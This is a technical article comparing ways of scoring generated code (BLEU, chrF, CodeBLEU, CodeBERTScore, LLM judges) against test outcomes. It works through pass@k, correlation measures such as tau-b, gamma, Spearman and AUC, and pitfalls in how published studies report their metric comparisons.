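# Metrics for generated code: token overlap, embeddings and language-model judges compared with test results

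## Scoring generated code: what is measured and against what

Code generation is the automatic writing of programs from a description in ordinary language, now done mostly by large language models (LLMs). The most direct way to measure how good the programs are is to run each one against a set of tests. Where nobody has written tests, or where running the code is impractical, researchers use metrics that work from the program's text alone. Some of these metrics compare the program with a known correct one, the reference solution. Others use a neural network trained to predict test results, or ask an LLM for a grade. To evaluate such a metric, researchers usually apply it to programs that have also been tested and check whether the programs that passed get the high scores.

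### Why the text is a poor guide

Suppose a function should return True if a word reads the same in both directions and False otherwise. The reference solution loops through the word and compares each letter with the one at the mirrored position. It returns False at the first mismatch and True if it reaches the end. Another correct program has no loop and checks in one line whether the reversed word equals the original. A third program is identical to the reference except for one operator, which is "equal" instead of "not equal". It returns False at the first match, so it wrongly returns False for "radar" and True for "ab".

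*Analyzing and Mitigating Surface Bias in Code Evaluation Metrics* (Dristi and Dwyer, 2025), the source of this example, compares each program with the reference in two ways. Surface similarity combines the edit distance between the two texts with the similarity of their syntax trees. Functional similarity is the share of machine-generated inputs on which the program and the reference return the same output. The buggy copy has a surface similarity of 0.99 and a functional similarity of 0.00, while the correct one-liner has 0.48 and 1.00. Any score that follows surface similarity therefore ranks the buggy copy above the correct program.

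Metrics that compare generated code with a reference solution can score a wrong program above a correct one. *CodeBERTScore* (Zhou, Alon and colleagues, 2023) gives a Java example in which the task is to find an item's position in a list. BLEU, a machine-translation metric that counts the short token sequences two texts share, gives a higher score to a program that only reports whether the item is present than to a correct program whose loop is written differently from the reference. The underlying problem, described in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), is that a task has a large and varied set of correct solutions, and the reference is only one of them.

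### Test outcomes and pass@k

A test supplies an input and checks the output, regardless of how the code is written. By the usual convention, a program counts as correct only if it passes every test for its task. *MultiPL-E* (Cassano, Gouwar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a function that should return the largest negative and the smallest positive integer in a list, or None where there is no such number. A program by Codex, OpenAI's 2021 code model, works when the list contains both kinds of number but crashes when it has only positive ones. The paper prints three of the twelve tests, and the program passes one of those three. It therefore scores 0, the same as a program that does nothing. Some studies instead give partial credit by using the share of tests passed.

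One test is rarely enough to show that a program is correct. The buggy palindrome program returns False for "abca" because the first and last letters match, which is the right answer only by chance.

Models also give different programs for the same task from one attempt to the next. Pass@k deals with this by asking how likely it is that at least one of k attempts passes. Chen and colleagues estimate it by having the model write n programs for a task, with n at least as large as k, and counting the c programs that pass:

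$$\text{pass@}k = \underset{\text{tasks}}{\mathbb{E}}\left[1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right]$$

The fraction is the chance that k programs, picked at random from the n, all fail. The symbol in front of the brackets stands for the average over tasks. Suppose a model writes five programs for one task and two of them pass. Then pass@1 is 1 − 3/5 = 0.4, the share that passed. For pass@2, three of the ten possible pairs contain only failures, so the result is 1 − 3/10 = 0.7. Chen and colleagues show that the simpler calculation, 1 − (1 − 0.4)² = 0.64, is biased. They used 200 programs per task.

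The survey *Large Language Models for Multilingual Code Intelligence* (2026) reports that pass@k has become the standard measure of functional correctness and describes BLEU and its code-specific variant CodeBLEU as increasingly marginal. Still, Dristi and Dwyer counted 93 works from 2021 to 2025 that used CodeBLEU for evaluation. *CodeForge-MA* (2026), which describes a multilingual code generation system, uses pass@1 as the primary measure and CodeBLEU only as a smoother signal of whether training is stable, because a pass/fail measure is hard to interpret early in training.

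### Why tests are often missing

Someone has to write the tests, and much of the world's code has none. *MATCH* (Ghoummaid, Tchuiev and colleagues, 2025) mentions the hardware language Verilog and the old business language COBOL, for which community testing is limited and automated tools may not exist, and company code whose documentation is kept internal. For some tasks it is hard even to define a test. *From Code to Courtroom* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a review of 42 studies in which LLMs grade software, gives the examples of training an AI model and scraping a website.

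Running tests also requires the right compiler and libraries, and because the code is untrusted, the machine needs protection from it. Chen and colleagues built a sandbox, an isolated environment in which a program could not alter the host computer or send data out of it. Building one is reasonable for a large laboratory but a nuisance for a researcher who wants to score outputs many times a day in several languages. Zhou and colleagues give this inconvenience as one reason for wanting a metric that doesn't require running the code.

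Even a complete test suite doesn't measure whether a person can read or maintain the program, and it treats all failures alike. Evtikhiev, Bogomolov and colleagues (2022), in *Out of the BLEU*, describe two failed attempts to remove the None values from a dictionary. One filters the dictionary in roughly the right way but has a stray closing bracket. The other just lists all the values. A developer could fix the first in seconds and would discard the second, but both score 0 on the tests.

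Developers could read the programs and grade them, but in a survey cited by He and colleagues, 84% of software engineering researchers agreed that human evaluation is problematic, mainly because of the time, cost and specialised knowledge it takes.

### Four families of metric

Every metric that avoids running the code takes the generated program as input. What else it needs decides where one can use it.

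Overlap metrics count what a generated program shares with the reference solution. BLEU compares tokens and chrF compares characters. CodeBLEU adds syntax structure and the flow of data between variables to BLEU's token comparison. Embedding metrics also need a reference, but they compare vectors that a neural network assigns to the tokens, so two different names for the same operation can count as similar. The main example, CodeBERTScore, gives its network the task description along with each program but compares only the vectors for the code.

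Trained metrics learn from programs labeled with, for example, a test outcome or a developer's rating. CodeScore learns to predict what share of the tests a program would pass, and has versions that take the task description, the reference solution, or both. MATCH learns to embed the task description and the program close together if the program performs the task.

An LLM judge needs no special training to score code. *ICE-Score* (Zhuo, 2023) gives a general-purpose model the task, the program, written grading criteria and, optionally, a reference solution, then asks for a score from 0 to 4. Other judges compare two programs or rank several.

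| Family | Examples | Task description | Reference solution | Labelled training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap metric | BLEU, chrF, CodeBLEU | no | yes | no |
| Embedding metric | CodeBERTScore | optional | yes | no |
| Trained metric | CodeScore | one or both of task and reference | one or both of task and reference | yes |
| Trained metric | MATCH | yes | no | yes |
| LLM judge | ICE-Score | yes | optional | usually no |

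A metric that needs only the task and the program is reference-free, which is an advantage for new tasks that nobody has solved correctly yet. A trained metric of this kind still depends on human work if its labels are test outcomes, because somebody had to write and run tests for the training tasks. The dataset on which Ghoummaid and colleagues compare MATCH with CodeScore has 15,679 training examples, with around 100 automatically constructed tests for each task.

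Dristi and Dwyer group the metrics differently, putting CodeBERTScore and CodeScore together because both use a pretrained model to compare a program with a reference. For somebody choosing a metric, the difference in labels probably matters more than this similarity.

### HumanEval and CoNaLa

Most of the early comparisons between metrics rest on two datasets. One supplies test outcomes and the other supplies human ratings.

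HumanEval, by Chen and colleagues, contains 164 small Python tasks. Each has a function signature, a description, a reference solution and an average of 7.7 tests. *Multi-Agent Collaboration for Multilingual Code Instruction Tuning* (2025) gives a later count of roughly 9.6 tests per task. The team wrote the HumanEval tasks by hand because their models had been trained on a large part of GitHub, the code-hosting site, which already contains solutions to many published exercises.

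Cassano and colleagues then translated the tasks into 18 more programming languages. Their software converts each function's signature, description and tests, but not its body, which the model has to write. Java and C++ therefore had tests but no reference solutions, and Zhou and colleagues had to take those from another translated version, HumanEval-X. The programs they scored in Java, C++, Python and JavaScript all came from Codex. Zhuo also scored Codex programs, sampling 20 per task to keep the cost of the LLM down. The results therefore show how well a metric separates one early model's correct programs from its mistakes, and a newer model may well make different mistakes.

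CoNaLa consists of questions from Stack Overflow with short Python answers, mostly a single line. Evtikhiev and colleagues collected five models' outputs for the 472 distinct tasks in its test set and asked programmers to grade them without knowing where each came from. A grade of 0 means the code is irrelevant to the problem, 2 means it needs significant changes but is still useful, and 4 means it solves the problem.

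Zhou and colleagues and Zhuo both report 2,860 rated snippets and explain the number as five outputs for each of 472 tasks, but 5 × 472 is 2,360. The other 500 were reference snippets, which the programmers in the original study also graded; a few tasks had more than one. The difference matters a little because a reference compared with itself gets a perfect score from an overlap metric and usually a good grade from a person, so including the references would make such metrics look better. Both later papers describe the data as model outputs, so the references were presumably left out. Zhuo found that the references' average grade was 3.4 out of 4.

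A more serious limit is that each model output received only about 4.5 grades on average. Evtikhiev and colleagues compared only whole models because, according to earlier work on machine translation that they cite, a stable score for a single item requires at least 15 grades. Zhou and colleagues and Zhuo later used the same grades for individual snippets. Some of the disagreement they found between metrics and people must be noise in the grades, which makes it hard to say how high a perfect metric could have scored.

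### Three uses of a metric

One use of a metric is to rank several programs written for the same task. An autocomplete tool, for instance, may generate ten suggestions, have no tests for them, and show the user one. Only the order of the scores matters here. Zhou and colleagues define the purpose of CodeBERTScore as giving the better program the higher score, and consider the absolute value less important.

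Researchers also rank models by averaging metric scores over many tasks. Errors on single programs can cancel out, but only if they do not favour one model and the average itself is meaningful. Evtikhiev and colleagues describe a CoNaLa task, joining a list of strings, where a useless answer gets a BLEU score of 48 out of 100. A model that gave only useless answers, each scoring 50, would have the same average as a model that scored 100 on half the tasks and 0 on the rest, even though the first would solve no tasks and the second would solve half.

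The most demanding use of a metric is to decide whether a single program is correct when there are no tests. This needs a cut-off that holds across tasks. Suppose a metric gives the correct program 0.9 and the wrong one 0.8 on one task, and 0.6 and 0.5 on another. It ranks the programs correctly on both tasks, but no single cut-off works, because any value low enough to accept the correct program at 0.6 also accepts the wrong one at 0.8, and any higher value rejects that correct program. High raw scores can also mislead, since Zhou and colleagues found an average CodeBERTScore similarity of 0.78 between random pairs of unrelated Java programs.

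## How agreement between a metric and test results is calculated

Published studies use different formulas to measure how closely a metric's scores agree with test results, and these formulas can give very different values for the same data.

### Five measures and a worked example

In a simple example, a metric gives five programs for the same task the scores 4, 3, 3, 1, 0. The first two programs pass the tests and the other three fail, so the outcomes are 1, 1, 0, 0, 0. The scores mostly rank correct programs above wrong ones, but one correct program and one wrong program both get a 3.

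The Pearson correlation measures how close the points lie to a straight line. If $s_i$ is the score of program $i$, $y_i$ is its outcome and bars stand for averages, then

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (s_i-\bar s)(y_i-\bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (s_i-\bar s)^2\,\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2}}$$

For the five programs this is 2.6/3.6 = 0.72. Pearson depends on the distances between scores, so one extreme point can dominate it. In *Ties Matter*, a study of how researchers evaluate machine-translation metrics, Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023) added one outlier to a noisy example and got a correlation of 0.99.

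The Spearman correlation is the Pearson correlation computed on ranks, with tied values sharing their average rank. The scores have ranks 5, 3.5, 3.5, 2, 1 and the outcomes have ranks 4.5, 4.5, 2, 2, 2, which gives a correlation of 0.74.

The remaining measures compare programs two at a time. Five programs make ten pairs. In four of them both programs have the same outcome (one pair of passes and three pairs of failures), so there is no order to get right. In the other six, one program passes and one fails. A pair is concordant if the passing program has the higher score and discordant if it has the lower one. Here C = 5 pairs are concordant, D = 0 are discordant, and one is tied at 3. Kendall's family of correlations starts from C − D, and its members differ in what they divide by. Write $T_y$ for the number of pairs tied only on outcome and $T_s$ for the number tied only on score:

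$$\gamma = \frac{C-D}{C+D} \qquad\qquad \tau_b = \frac{C-D}{\sqrt{(C+D+T_y)(C+D+T_s)}}$$

Gamma drops tied pairs and comes to 5/5 = 1.00, while tau-b keeps them in the denominator and comes to 5/√(9 × 6) = 5/√54 = 0.68.

The last measure is the area under the ROC curve, or AUC. The ROC curve plots the share of passing programs accepted against the share of failing programs accepted as the cut-off score for acceptance is lowered. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen passing program outscores a randomly chosen failing one, with a tie counting as half. Here that is 5.5/6 = 0.92. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a value of 0 for each of the four correlations.

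| Measure | Scores 4, 3, 3, 1, 0 | Scores 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 | Scores 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson | 0.72 | 0.87 | 1 |
| Spearman | 0.74 | 0.87 | 1 |
| Tau-b | 0.68 | 0.77 | 1 |
| Gamma | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| AUC | 0.92 | 1 | 1 |

### Why a perfect ranking can score below 1

Suppose a metric gives five programs the scores 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, and only the first two programs are correct. The scores separate correct from wrong programs perfectly, yet tau-b is only 0.775 and Spearman 0.866. This is because the scores also rank programs within each group, where the test results are the same, and both formulas count those extra distinctions as disagreement. A score with only two values can avoid these distinctions and reach 1.

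The highest correlation a metric can reach depends on the share of programs that pass. In a large set where half pass, a metric that gives every program a different score can reach at most 0.71 on tau-b and 0.87 on Spearman. If only a tenth pass, the limits fall to 0.42 and 0.52. A metric may therefore have a lower correlation in C++ than in Python only because a smaller share of the model's C++ programs passed.

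For pass/fail outcomes and scores without ties, the two correlations also stand in a fixed ratio. Let p of the n programs pass and q fail. Every pass-fail pair is then either concordant or discordant, so C + D = pq and

$$\tau_b = \frac{C-D}{\sqrt{pq\cdot n(n-1)/2}}$$

For Spearman, the ranks of the passing programs add up to (C − D)/2 more than they would on average by chance. Putting this into the formula gives

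$$r_s = (C-D)\sqrt{\frac{3}{pq\,(n^2-1)}} \qquad\text{and so}\qquad \frac{r_s}{\tau_b} = \sqrt{\frac{1.5\,n}{n+1}}$$

C, D, p and q all cancel, so the ratio is the same for a good metric and a bad one. It is 1.195 for 20 programs and approaches 1.22 as the number of programs grows.

The tables in the ICE-Score paper fit this ratio, though Zhuo doesn't mention it. Within tasks, BLEU's average Spearman correlation with test outcomes is .268 and its average Kendall's tau is .225, a ratio of 1.19. With all programs pooled, the figures are .304 and .248, a ratio of 1.23.

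For ICE-Score without a reference solution, the ratios are only 1.02 and 1.03. A score with two values would give a ratio of exactly 1, and five grades used equally often in a large pool would give about 1.12. So although ICE-Score has a scale from 0 to 4, it worked almost like a pass/fail verdict. Either nearly all programs got one of two grades, or most got the same grade and the rest were spread across the others. The prompt may be part of the reason, since its criteria for functional correctness describe only grades 0 and 4.

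### When tau and Spearman name different winners

This matters when comparing ICE-Score with METEOR, an overlap metric that matches single tokens. When the programs are pooled and the results are averaged over four languages, reference-free ICE-Score scores slightly higher than METEOR on tau (.313 to .309) but lower on Spearman (.322 to .379), so looking at only one coefficient would make the comparison seem more settled than it is.

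METEOR's scores have few ties, so its maximum possible correlation with test results is lower on tau-b than on Spearman. ICE-Score takes nearly two values, so its maximum is about the same on both. AUC can reach 1 for either metric. Zhuo gives no AUC, but one can estimate it by assuming that half the programs pass and that ICE-Score used two grades equally often. The pooled AUC would then be about 0.72 for METEOR and 0.66 for ICE-Score. Within tasks, ICE-Score leads on both published correlations, .336 to .251 on tau and .343 to .298 on Spearman, but the same assumptions give both metrics an AUC of about 0.67. These estimates are rough because the real pass rates differ from task to task, but they suggest that a good part of ICE-Score's published lead over METEOR may come from the correlation formulas.

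Deutsch and colleagues found the same problem in translation, where raters often give several outputs the same grade. In their example, the human grades are 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 2. One metric gives 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 1, so it gets one of the 15 pairs wrong. Another gives 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, so it gets six pairs wrong because it separates the four outputs that the raters considered equal. Tau-b is nearly the same for both, at .78 and .77. Deutsch and colleagues propose the share of all pairs that a metric orders or ties correctly, which is .93 for the first metric and .60 for the second. Because metrics with continuous scores almost never produce exact ties, Deutsch and colleagues also search for the difference in score below which two outputs should count as equal.

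This pairwise accuracy is less suited to pass/fail outcomes because it would penalize a metric for giving different scores to two failing programs, even if one is only missing a bracket and the other is useless. AUC leaves such pairs out.

### Why tables from different papers cannot be merged

The CodeBERTScore and ICE-Score papers both report a "Kendall-Tau" correlation with test outcomes on HumanEval, for the same four languages and several of the same metrics. The two papers use that name for different quantities, so their tables can't be combined.

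Zhou and colleagues define their tau as (C − D)/(C + D), which is gamma, and count only pairs of programs written for the same task. Zhuo called the functions of SciPy, a Python library for scientific computing, with their default settings. According to the documentation of SciPy, the default is tau-b. The samples differ as well, because Zhuo took 20 programs per task from an average of nearly 200. The figures for METEOR show the result:

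| Language | Gamma within tasks (CodeBERTScore paper) | Tau-b within tasks (ICE-Score paper) | Spearman (CodeBERTScore paper) | Pooled Spearman (ICE-Score paper) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java | .558 | .358 | .383 | .389 |
| C++ | .301 | .174 | .321 | .319 |
| Python | .418 | .276 | .402 | .427 |
| JavaScript | .324 | .195 | .415 | .380 |

Changing only the formula brings the CodeBERTScore figure for Java, .558, close to the .358 in the ICE-Score paper. For scores without ties, tau-b equals gamma multiplied by √(2pq/(n(n − 1))), where p of the n programs pass and q fail. If 10 of 20 programs pass, the factor is 0.73 and .558 becomes .40. If 5 pass, the factor is 0.63 and .558 becomes .35. The conversion is approximate because pass rates vary between tasks and METEOR gives tied scores to identical programs.

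The Spearman columns help isolate the effect of the sample. The Spearman formula that Zhou and colleagues print is not restricted to a single task, and their METEOR figures resemble Zhuo's pooled ones, so they probably pooled the programs too. If so, the two Spearman columns apply the same formula to different samples. They differ by at most .035, while the tau columns differ by .20 on Java and by at least .12 in every language. Most of the tau difference must therefore come from the formula, although a sample of 20 could affect a within-task figure more than a pooled one.

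Merging Zhuo's table with the one by Zhou and colleagues would be misleading. ICE-Score's tau of .427 on Java is the highest in Zhuo's table but would be the lowest in the other, below the .471 of CrystalBLEU, a version of BLEU that ignores the most common token sequences.

*Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), for example, avoids the ambiguity by naming tau-b and stating that it calculates each measure within each query and then averages the results.

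### Within tasks or across them

Example-level correlation is the average of the correlations within each task. For M tasks it is

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \text{Corr}(\text{scores and outcomes of the programs for task } j)$$

Corpus-level correlation is a single figure calculated across all the programs, which suits a user who wants one cut-off for all tasks. Example-level correlation suits a tool that has to choose among several programs for one task.

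In the earlier example, a metric scored a correct and a wrong program 0.9 and 0.8 on one task, and 0.6 and 0.5 on another. Its example-level correlation is perfect because the correct program scores higher on each task. Pooling the programs from both tasks makes one of the four pass-fail pairs discordant, since the wrong program from the first task (0.8) scores higher than the correct program from the second (0.6). Gamma therefore falls to (3 − 1)/4 = 0.5.

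Pooling programs from different tasks can also raise the correlation. Suppose nine of ten programs pass on an easy task and one of ten on a hard task, and a metric gives every program for the easy task a 1 and every program for the hard task a 0. The metric can't distinguish between programs for the same task, yet its corpus-level correlation with test results is 0.8, whether by Pearson, Spearman or tau-b. In Zhuo's tables, METEOR's Spearman correlation rises from .231 within tasks to .380 pooled for JavaScript, and from .208 to .319 for C++. Some of the pooled correlation for these two languages probably reflects which tasks Codex found easy. For Java, pooling lowers the correlation from .425 to .389.

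An average over tasks also leaves some tasks out. If every program for a task passes, or every one fails, there is no order to predict and the correlation formulas divide by zero. SciPy returns "not a number" for such constant data, and Deutsch and colleagues report that in practice researchers drop the group from the average. This happens more often with small samples. If 3 of 200 programs for a task are correct, a random sample of 20 will contain no correct program 73% of the time. The remaining tasks are mostly of medium difficulty for the model that wrote the programs.

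A metric can cause the same gap by giving every program for a task the same score, and this can raise its average. Deutsch and colleagues rounded the scores of Metric-X, a translation metric, into a few coarse buckets. Its average tau-b rose by a large margin because sentences whose translations were hard to tell apart became ties and dropped out. They also found this effect in real results, where MaTESe, a metric with few distinct scores, had an average tau-b of .281 against .270 for Metric-X. MaTESe's average covered only 773 sentences, while Metric-X's covered 1,133. On the 773 sentences where both could be scored, Metric-X was ahead with .296. The same distortion can affect LLM judges that grade code from 0 to 4, so a study of them should report how many tasks each average covers.

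### Easy cases raise the figure

Correlations are also higher when a dataset mixes very good programs with very bad ones. *Benchmarking Code LLM-as-a-Judge via Constrained Perturbation and Calibration*, by Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), pairs some programs with tasks they were not written for. The Spearman correlation between chrF++, a variant of chrF, and the benchmark's quality scores is .46 with those programs and .13 without them.

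*LaajMeter* (Amram, Farchi and colleagues, 2025) simulated judges with known amounts of noise and measured how often each one rated the output of the better of two models at least as high as the other's. When the models' true average scores were half a point apart on a 30-point scale, the noisiest of ten judges did so on 57% of inputs and the least noisy on 65%. When the averages were five points apart, the figures were 80% and 94%. One can therefore tell little about a judge from a result of 80% without knowing how different the models were.

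Amram and colleagues found Kendall's tau much steadier. It ranged from .79 for the best judge to .48 for the worst for the closest pair of models, and from .68 to .45 for models five points apart. But their tau compares a judge's scores for one model with the same judge's scores for the other, without using correct answers. A judge that graded only the difficulty of the input would get a very high tau, so this measure can't replace a comparison with test outcomes.

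### How certain a correlation is

A correlation calculated on 164 tasks would be somewhat different on another 164. The bootstrap is the usual way to estimate this variation, and *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics using Resampling Methods* (2021) describes how to apply it to metrics. The procedure starts with a table of scores that has one row per model and one column per input. It draws the same number of rows at random, allowing repeats, then does the same for the columns and calculates the correlation on the new table. After many repetitions, the range of the middle 95% of these correlations is a 95% confidence interval.

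One can also resample only the inputs or only the models, and the interval then covers only that source of uncertainty. For code, the inputs are tasks, and all programs for a task should stay together when it is drawn, because 20 attempts at one problem are not independent. The early HumanEval comparisons used programs from Codex alone, so an interval for them would cover new tasks but not new models.

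Zhuo's 0.004 lead for ICE-Score over METEOR on pooled tau is very small by this standard. Twenty programs for each of 164 tasks make 3,280 per language. Even if these were all independent, a correlation of 0.3 would have a standard error of about 0.016 in one language and 0.008 averaged over four. Both metrics scored the same programs, so their errors are partly correlated, and calculating the exact uncertainty of the difference would require a bootstrap that resamples both metrics' scores jointly. METEOR's lead of 0.057 on Spearman is less likely to be chance.

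More recent studies of code judges report confidence intervals. In *LLM-as-a-Judge for Contest-Style Human-AI Co-Creation*, Amin, Watanobe and colleagues (2026) compared four LLM judges with the official verdicts on 517 attempts at programming-contest problems. They calculated the intervals with a bootstrap that keeps related attempts together. Claude had an AUC of 0.70 (interval 0.63 to 0.76) and Gemini had 0.77 (0.72 to 0.82). They describe the two as indistinguishable. Without the intervals, a reader could have taken the difference of 0.07 as clear evidence that Gemini was the better judge.

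### When error rates say more

Somebody who has to accept or reject a program needs to know how often the decision will be wrong, and a rank correlation doesn't show this. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is one alternative. It compares two yes/no variables, here the metric's verdict and the test outcome. With A for correct programs accepted, B for wrong programs accepted, E for correct programs rejected and F for wrong programs rejected,

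$$\text{MCC} = \frac{AF - BE}{\sqrt{(A+B)(A+E)(F+B)(F+E)}}$$

For two yes/no variables, the Matthews correlation coefficient equals the Pearson, Spearman and Kendall tau-b coefficients. Wang and colleagues chose it because it treats both classes alike and, unlike plain accuracy, does not reward random guessing.

Accuracy can be high even when a judge can't tell correct programs from incorrect ones. If 90% of programs are wrong, a judge that rejects everything is right 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance from the observed agreement, then dividing by the largest value that difference could have, which gives that judge a score of 0. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) recommends kappa or a similar measure as the headline figure for LLM judges. On three general benchmarks, it found average kappas 10, 24 and 39 percentage points below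 the raw agreement. Its explanation of the largest gap assumes chance agreement of one third, which would turn 80% raw agreement into a kappa of 0.70, not the 0.48 it gives, but the recommendation doesn't depend on that figure.

MCC still combines two kinds of mistake that may have very different consequences. In the five-program example, a cut-off of 3 accepts both correct programs and one of the three wrong ones, for an MCC of 0.67. A cut-off of 4 accepts no wrong program but rejects one of the two correct ones, for an MCC of 0.61. The values are close, but a team that merges code automatically would much prefer the second cut-off, while a programmer who reads every suggestion anyway might prefer the first. The false acceptance rate (the share of wrong programs accepted) and the false rejection rate (the share of correct programs rejected) show this difference. There may also be fewer cut-offs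 to choose from than the scale suggests. When Amin and colleagues asked their judges for the probability that each attempt would succeed, one judge used only 8 distinct values.

Even the two error rates need to be reported with the pass rate. Suppose a judge wrongly accepts 10% of wrong programs and wrongly rejects 10% of correct ones. If half of 1,000 programs are correct, it accepts 450 correct programs and 50 wrong ones, and its MCC is 0.80. If only 100 are correct, it accepts 90 correct programs and 90 wrong ones, so half of the programs it accepts are wrong, and its MCC falls to 0.62.

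## Metrics that count shared tokens and structure

Overlap metrics are the oldest of the four families and require the least compute. Most come from machine translation. Researchers first applied them to code unchanged and later added comparisons of syntax and data flow.

### BLEU step by step

Papineni, Roukos and colleagues designed the BLEU metric for translated sentences (*Bleu*, 2002). It counts n-grams, sequences of n consecutive tokens. Suppose a function should return the larger of two numbers. The reference solution is `return max(a, b)`, which has seven tokens if each bracket and comma counts as one. A model writes `return min(a, b)`, which returns the smaller number.

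The calculation starts with precision, the share of the candidate's n-grams that also occur in the reference. Six of the seven single tokens do, so p₁ = 6/7. Four of the six pairs of neighbouring tokens do, all except "return min" and "min (", so p₂ = 4/6.

Clipping limits the number of times an n-gram can count as a match to the number of times it occurs in the reference. A correct alternative, `return a if a > b else b`, contains `a` and `b` twice each, but the reference contains each only once, so the alternative's p₁ is 3/8 rather than 5/8. Without clipping, a program that only repeated the letter `a` would have a p₁ of 1.

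The next step is the geometric mean of the precisions. A simplified BLEU that uses only single tokens and pairs gives the min program √(6/7 × 4/6) = 0.76. Standard BLEU uses n-grams of one to four tokens:

$$\text{BLEU} = \text{BP}\cdot(p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4} \qquad\qquad \text{BP} = \min\left(1,\; e^{\,1-r/c}\right)$$

Here r is the length of the reference and c the length of the candidate. BP, the brevity penalty, is needed because a very short candidate can have perfect precision. If the reference is `return max(a, b)` and the model writes only `max(a, b)`, every n-gram occurs in the reference and all precisions are 1. The final score therefore equals the penalty, e^(1 − 7/6) ≈ 0.85, although the Python function would now return `None`.

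When BLEU uses all four sequence lengths, the min program scores 0.64. The correct alternative scores 0 because it shares no token pairs with the reference, and one zero makes the geometric mean zero. Evtikhiev and colleagues point out that a seven-token candidate also scores 0 if only its fourth token is wrong, since every four-token sequence in it contains that token. Smoothing methods replace these zeros with small values, but the score then depends on the method. For a whole dataset, BLEU adds up the counts from all tasks before dividing, so the result can differ from the average of the individual task scores.

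### What ROUGE-L, METEOR and chrF change

ROUGE-L is based on the longest sequence of tokens that occurs in both programs in the same order, with gaps allowed. For the correct alternative, this is "return", "a", "b". These three tokens make up 3/8 of the candidate (precision) and 3/7 of the reference (recall), and the score is their harmonic mean, 0.40.

METEOR pairs single tokens, starting with identical words, then words with the same stem, then synonyms from the English dictionary WordNet, and finally listed paraphrases. It combines precision and recall, and lowers the score if the matched tokens are scattered in many separate pieces. The stems and synonyms are English, so they can help with code only where names consist of ordinary English words.

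chrF compares sequences of one to six characters and ignores spaces. It averages precision P and recall R over the six lengths and gives recall twice the importance:

$$\text{chrF} = \frac{5\,P\,R}{4P+R}$$

The score gives partial credit for similar names, such as getUser and get_user. It also doesn't depend on how software splits code into tokens, a choice that can greatly affect BLEU. Tran, Tran and colleagues (2019), in *Does BLEU Score Work for Code Migration?*, found correct C# methods that lost points because a space before a bracket turned one token into two.

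| Program | Correct? | BLEU | ROUGE-L | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `return min(a, b)` | no | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| `max(a, b)` | no | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.52 |
| `return a if a > b else b` | yes | 0 | 0.40 | 0.31 |

All three metrics rank the correct program last. The example is deliberately unfavourable, but the metrics always penalise departures from the reference. A second reference would help if it happened to use the same approach as the candidate.

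### CodeBLEU

Ren, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *CodeBLEU*, tried to make BLEU more suitable for code by adding three further comparisons:

$$\text{CodeBLEU} = w_1\,\text{BLEU} + w_2\,\text{BLEU}_{\text{weight}} + w_3\,\text{Match}_{\text{ast}} + w_4\,\text{Match}_{\text{df}}$$

The second part is the precision of single tokens, with the same brevity penalty, but the language's keywords (such as "return" or "int") count five times as much as other tokens. The third part uses the abstract syntax tree, which represents how expressions and statements nest. It removes the leaves, which hold the names, and calculates the share of the reference's subtrees that also occur in the candidate. The fourth part compares data flow. It lists where each variable's value comes from, renames the variables in order of appearance, and calculates the share of the reference's data-flow links that also occur in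 the candidate.

Ren and colleagues gave each part of CodeBLEU a weight of 0.25 in their main results, but recommended weights of 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4 for general use. Papers may use either set, so a CodeBLEU score is ambiguous unless its weights are reported.

Ignoring names helps when a correct program differs from the reference only in the names it uses. In one of Ren and colleagues' examples, two functions differ only in the name of a local variable. The pair scores 75.7 out of 100 on BLEU, 100 on both structural parts of CodeBLEU, and 88.0 on CodeBLEU overall with equal weights.

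The same feature hides some serious mistakes. In the example above, min and max are names too. Without them, the two programs have the same tree and data flow, so both structural parts give a perfect score. CodeBLEU gives the wrong program 0.89 with equal weights and 0.96 with the recommended ones, compared with 0.64 from BLEU. Data flow does detect one kind of mistake that the tree match misses. Ren and colleagues describe a function that calculates an average, stores it in y, and then returns the sum x by mistake. BLEU is 95.5 and the tree match is 100. Only the data-flow part reflects the error, but even if half of the data-flow links failed to match, the equally weighted total would still be about 86.

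To test the metric, Ren and colleagues asked ten programmers to grade outputs from 1 to 5 on three tasks: writing Java methods from descriptions, translating Java into C#, and fixing bugs in Java. They calculated the Pearson correlation between the systems' average grades and their metric scores.

| Measure | Text to code | Translation | Bug fixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | .967 | .940 | .923 |
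| CodeBLEU | .977 | .970 | .979 |
| Exact match with the reference | .912 | .968 | .999 |

These correlations are weak evidence because each is based on only three or four systems. For bug fixing, which had three, even a correlation of .979 has a p-value of about 0.13. The gap between .967 and .977 on four systems could easily be chance. In every task, at least one of the three added parts alone had a higher correlation than the complete CodeBLEU. Ren and colleagues chose the recommended weights by trying seven combinations on the same data, so the choice adds no independent support for CodeBLEU.

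In the bug-fixing results, the weakest system scored 90.4 on BLEU and 80.8 on CodeBLEU, but only 3% of its outputs matched the reference and its average grade was 1.4 out of 5. A bug fix usually changes only a few tokens, so a function that still has the bug shares nearly all its text with the repaired one.

### RUBY and CrystalBLEU

RUBY, which Tran and colleagues developed for translating Java into C#, compares the two programs at the most abstract level available:

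$$\text{RUBY} = \begin{cases} \text{similarity of dependency graphs} & \text{if both graphs can be built}\\ \text{similarity of syntax trees} & \text{otherwise, if both trees can be built}\\ \text{similarity of token strings} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

A program dependency graph records which parts of a program depend on values or conditions from other parts. At each level, RUBY counts the edits needed to turn one version into the other, divides that count by a measure of size, and subtracts the result from 1.

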